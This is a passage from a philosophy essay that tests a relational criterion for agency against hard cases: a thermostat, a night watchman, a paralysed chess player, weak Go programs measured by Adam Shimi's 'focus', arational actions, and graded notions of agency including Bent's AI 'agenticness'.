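| Guidance by the whole system | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Yes, but not of the pupils |
| Norms that the system sets for itself | No | No | Yes, if its metabolism affects its swimming | Yes, but not in a tremor |
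| Learned control | No | Only if it learned to play | Probably not | Yes, but not at birth |

None of them clearly counts the thermostat as an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) also excludes it, by requiring an agent to model the world, evaluate alternative actions and be able to choose the best. So if the relational criterion requires only the three conditions, goal-oriented reactions are not enough for agency.

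A defender can strengthen the criterion by adding the futility check. The thermostat fails this check, so the stronger criterion excludes it without appealing to beliefs, metabolism or learning. The chess engine can still pass the check within the game. People who think an agent must have something at stake will still say that passing isn't enough. Further tests of the engine's replies couldn't settle this disagreement, because both sides already agree on what the replies would be.

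### Someone who always does the same thing

An agent without goal-oriented reactions would show that they aren't necessary for agency. A night watchman whose job is to stay at his desk unless the alarm rings could be such an agent if the alarm never rings. His best course is the same every night, and he always takes it. Because his response never varies, the information score I(A;R|K) is 0, as it would be for a cardboard figure in his chair.

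The obvious defence is that the criterion concerns what a system would do. Unlike the cardboard figure, the watchman would get up if the alarm rang. He is in the same position as Frankfurt's coasting driver.

Frankfurt's 1969 thought experiment, the model for the gardener with the hidden sprinkler, complicates this. Suppose someone secretly watches the watchman and will force him to stay in his chair if he shows any sign of deciding to leave. He would then stay even if the alarm rang. Yet on a quiet night he still stays of his own accord. Frankfurt used such cases to argue that people can be morally responsible for what they do even if they couldn't have done otherwise. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that this conflicts with Frankfurt's own account of guidance, and that if actions require guidance, the thought experiment no longer works. One can see why, since the driver guides the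 car by being able to correct its course, and the hidden observer has taken away the watchman's comparable ability to leave his chair.

The relational criterion can still hold in this case if we test the watchman separately from the hidden observer. When the alarm rings, the watchman starts to get up, or at least decides to. The observer needs some such sign to know when to step in, and that sign is a response that varies with the alarm.

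A stranger case is a being that wants only to sit still. It too might seem to be an agent that never varies its response, since nothing would lead it to get up. If someone tips it off the chair and it climbs back, though, it does respond in a goal-oriented way. If it just lies there, only an inner desire that never affects anything could distinguish it from the cardboard figure. The standard theory wouldn't count it as an agent either, because that theory requires an agent's desires to be able to cause its movements. Having to deny that such a being is an agent seems a minor drawback.

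### A paralysed chess player

A chess player who is completely paralysed may still be conscious and following a game. She can't move a piece, speak or blink, so she makes no outward responses that vary with the state of the game, but it would be absurd to say that she has stopped being an agent. If the criterion were based only on movements, it would not distinguish her from someone who has just died.

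One way to defend the claim that agency requires goal-oriented response is to say that an agent needs only the capacity to act, which someone can have without exercising it. A pianist locked in a room without a piano still has the capacity to play, because she lacks only an instrument. A chess player who is temporarily paralysed may be in a similar position. The defence is weaker if the player's nerves will never recover, because she then lacks more than the opportunity to act.

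The other defence is to count mental responses. She decides on one reply when White's bishop threatens her queen and on a different one when the bishop is harmless. Like the engine's moves, her decisions vary with the threat, although nobody else can observe them. This defence works only if deciding is something she does. Galen Strawson has argued that thoughts are hardly ever actions. To think a certain thought intentionally, it seems one would first have to intend to think that very thought, and so would already have it in mind. Alfred Mele replies that she needs only to intend to settle what to play. She makes a decision intentionally, even though she didn't intend in advance to decide on this particular move.

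The definition in *Defining Agency* divides the case differently, because it counts a system as an agent only for a particular exchange with its surroundings. If a machine breathes for the player, she isn't the agent of her breathing, just as the kitten isn't the agent of its warming. She may still be an agent in other respects. The dead person isn't an agent in any of those respects, because they no longer make decisions that could vary.

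### Playing badly

The third condition for goal-oriented reactions is that the variation serves the goal. Bad players seem to fail this condition, since they aim to win but usually lose. In *Focus* (2020), Adam Shimi imagines the Go program AlphaGo playing against its stronger successor, AlphaZero. AlphaGo would lose consistently, but Shimi thinks it would still be just as directed at winning.

The case shows a problem with one way of testing the condition. If we compared AlphaGo's win rate against AlphaZero with that of a counterpart that moves at random, both might be zero, and by this measure AlphaGo would gain nothing from its choice of moves. We could avoid this by using weaker opponents, or by measuring a more immediate effect of each move, such as how many stones the program saves.

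Shimi's own proposal is to measure *focus*, which is how much a system is trying to reach a goal, separately from how well it succeeds. The calculation has four steps:

1. State the goal as a set of situations, and give a reward of 1 for being in any of them and 0 otherwise.
2. Collect all the policies that training on this reward could produce, including those from early in training, which are still bad at the task.
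3. Measure how far the system's policy is from the nearest of these, for instance by counting the situations in which the two select different actions.
4. The smaller the distance, the greater the focus.

A program that has trained only briefly and loses to everyone can have as much focus as a champion. Shimi allows that competence still matters when it is very low, because someone who plays badly enough may not seem to be trying at all.

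Shimi also admitted that competence re-enters the calculation. If training may start from any policy and stop immediately, it can produce every policy, so even the pawn mover has perfect focus on checkmate. He therefore suggested requiring enough training to update the value of every situation at least once. Joe Collman, commenting on the proposal, pointed out that a program that had visited every position in Go would already be extremely capable. Shimi later dropped the requirement without having a replacement.

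Michele Campolo, another commenter, showed that very different goals can be hard to tell apart. In Campolo's example, two systems move along a row of 1,000 squares, and from each square they can either step forward or go back to the start. One system aims for square 500 and the other for square 501. Their best policies differ only on square 500, where the first system goes back and the second steps forward, so they agree on 99.9% of squares. Each system therefore has almost perfect focus on the other's goal.

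Broad goals cause a similar problem. A system that only ever fetches bananas would count as perfectly focused on the goal "fetch bananas or win at chess". Collman suggested testing the system in many environments, including one with no bananas where checkmate is one move away. A system with the broader goal would play the move. Shimi liked the idea but noted that focus on a broader goal is always at least as great as focus on a narrower goal it includes. The goal of being in any situation at all always gets the maximum. He therefore wanted to give more trivial goals less weight, which brings back the trivialisation problem in a new form.

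Rohin Shah objected to the phrase "all policies that training could produce". If every possible training method counts, some method will produce any given policy. If only a few simple methods count, the trained policies may not carry over to new situations the way one expects a goal-directed system's behaviour to. Shimi conceded that training might not be the right basis for the measure. A commenter called xuan described a different approach, modelling a system as a planner that searches for a route to its goal and stops when its time runs out. This distinguishes a good planner that stops too soon from a bad one that searches for a long time and still chooses badly.

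None of this gives a finished measure, but the criterion needs only part of what Shimi wanted. It has to separate the direction of a response from its success, and one way is to judge the response by what the system has registered. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* gives the example of someone deciding whether to walk to work. Walking is worth 5 if it stays dry and −5 if it rains. If the chance of rain is 80%, the expected value of walking is

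0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3

If taking the bus is worth 0, the person should take it. Someone who wrongly puts the chance of rain at 20% calculates that walking is worth +3, so they walk and will probably get wet. But they would have taken the bus if they had known the true chance, so their decision still varies with the goal relation as they see it. An incompetent chess player is like this person, but makes such mistakes in many positions. As with Bennett's animals, however, we need independent evidence of what the player has registered.

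### Tearing up a photograph

In 1991, the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse argued against the view that every intentional action comes from a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Her counterexamples were what she called *arational* actions, such as jumping for joy, ruffling a child's hair out of affection, or gouging out the eyes in a photograph of a hated rival. People do these things intentionally but not to achieve anything, and they wouldn't do them without the emotion. A woman who attacks the photograph doesn't believe that this will hurt her rival.

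Such actions also seem to be mere reactions under the definition used here. One can reply that the woman with the photograph carries out her action in a goal-oriented way. If the photograph is behind glass, she breaks the glass, and if the paper is too tough for her nails, she finds scissors. She would stop if she saw that it was a picture of someone else. So her movements vary with what it takes to destroy that photograph, even though she has no further purpose in destroying it.

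The reply doesn't work for jumping for joy, because naming the goal as being off the ground only redescribes the jump. Some philosophers go further and hold that a person can begin an action for no reason and without any prior intention. If they are right, goal-oriented reactions are not necessary for *action*, though they may still be necessary for being an *agent*, because the person who jumps for joy can also do things for a purpose.

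To refute this weaker claim, one would need a creature that could only jump for joy. Its jumps might depend on good news, and so vary with what a situation means for its goals, but they wouldn't help it achieve those goals. They would meet the first condition but fail the third. It is unclear whether such a creature would be an agent, and most people would probably say that it has feelings but can't do anything about them.

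### Agency in degrees

The hard cases might seem less troubling if agency comes in degrees. Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist quoted in Quanta Magazine, is wary of definitions that sort things into agents and non-agents, because he doesn't think agency divides things that way. His colleague Henry Potter would like researchers to develop ways to measure different dimensions of agency.

Others suspect that there is nothing new to measure. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha says that "agency" often seems to be only a fancy synonym for *plasticity*, an organism's ability to respond in different ways to a given stimulus. In a 2025 critique, DiFrisco and Richard Gawne called biological agency "a concept without a research program". Okasha's complaint partly applies to the relational criterion, because its first condition is a form of plasticity. But the criterion also requires that the differences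 in response follow the goal relation and serve the goal, and the devaluation experiments show that this is testable.

In the computer science paper *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) sets three minimum requirements for an AI system to count as an agent. It must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue its goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and keep a record of the environment's state between interactions. Systems that meet all three are then rated by degree on five dimensions, including autonomy, learning and the ability to stay coherent over time. Bent calls the result "agenticness" to avoid any claim about agency in the philosophical sense.

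Purely reactive systems fall below Bent's threshold for agency, as expected, but a chess engine may too. An engine that reads the whole position afresh on each turn and keeps nothing from the last one has no lasting record, although it may play just as well without one. Bent also requires goals that adapt to the environment, and the engine's goal is always checkmate. These requirements are suited to describing AI systems consistently, but they don't correspond to the difference between the engine and the pawn mover.

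Even if agency comes in degrees, how much of it a rock has depends on what the scale measures. A scale based on the information score alone would rank the rock in the bowl equal to the engine, while one based on the futility check would give the rock zero. Choosing between these scales requires the same arguments that people gave when they were trying to draw a line between agents and non-agents.

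A scale can also have a real zero. People can be more or less wealthy, but someone who owns nothing has no wealth at all. If agency is like wealth, "rocks are not agents" can be exactly true even though agency comes in degrees. If it is more like height, as Flint's comparison of the ball and the robot suggests, then a rock has a very small amount of it, just as a mouse has some height without being tall. "Rocks are not agents" would then mean only that rocks have less agency than the level that matters for the purpose at hand.
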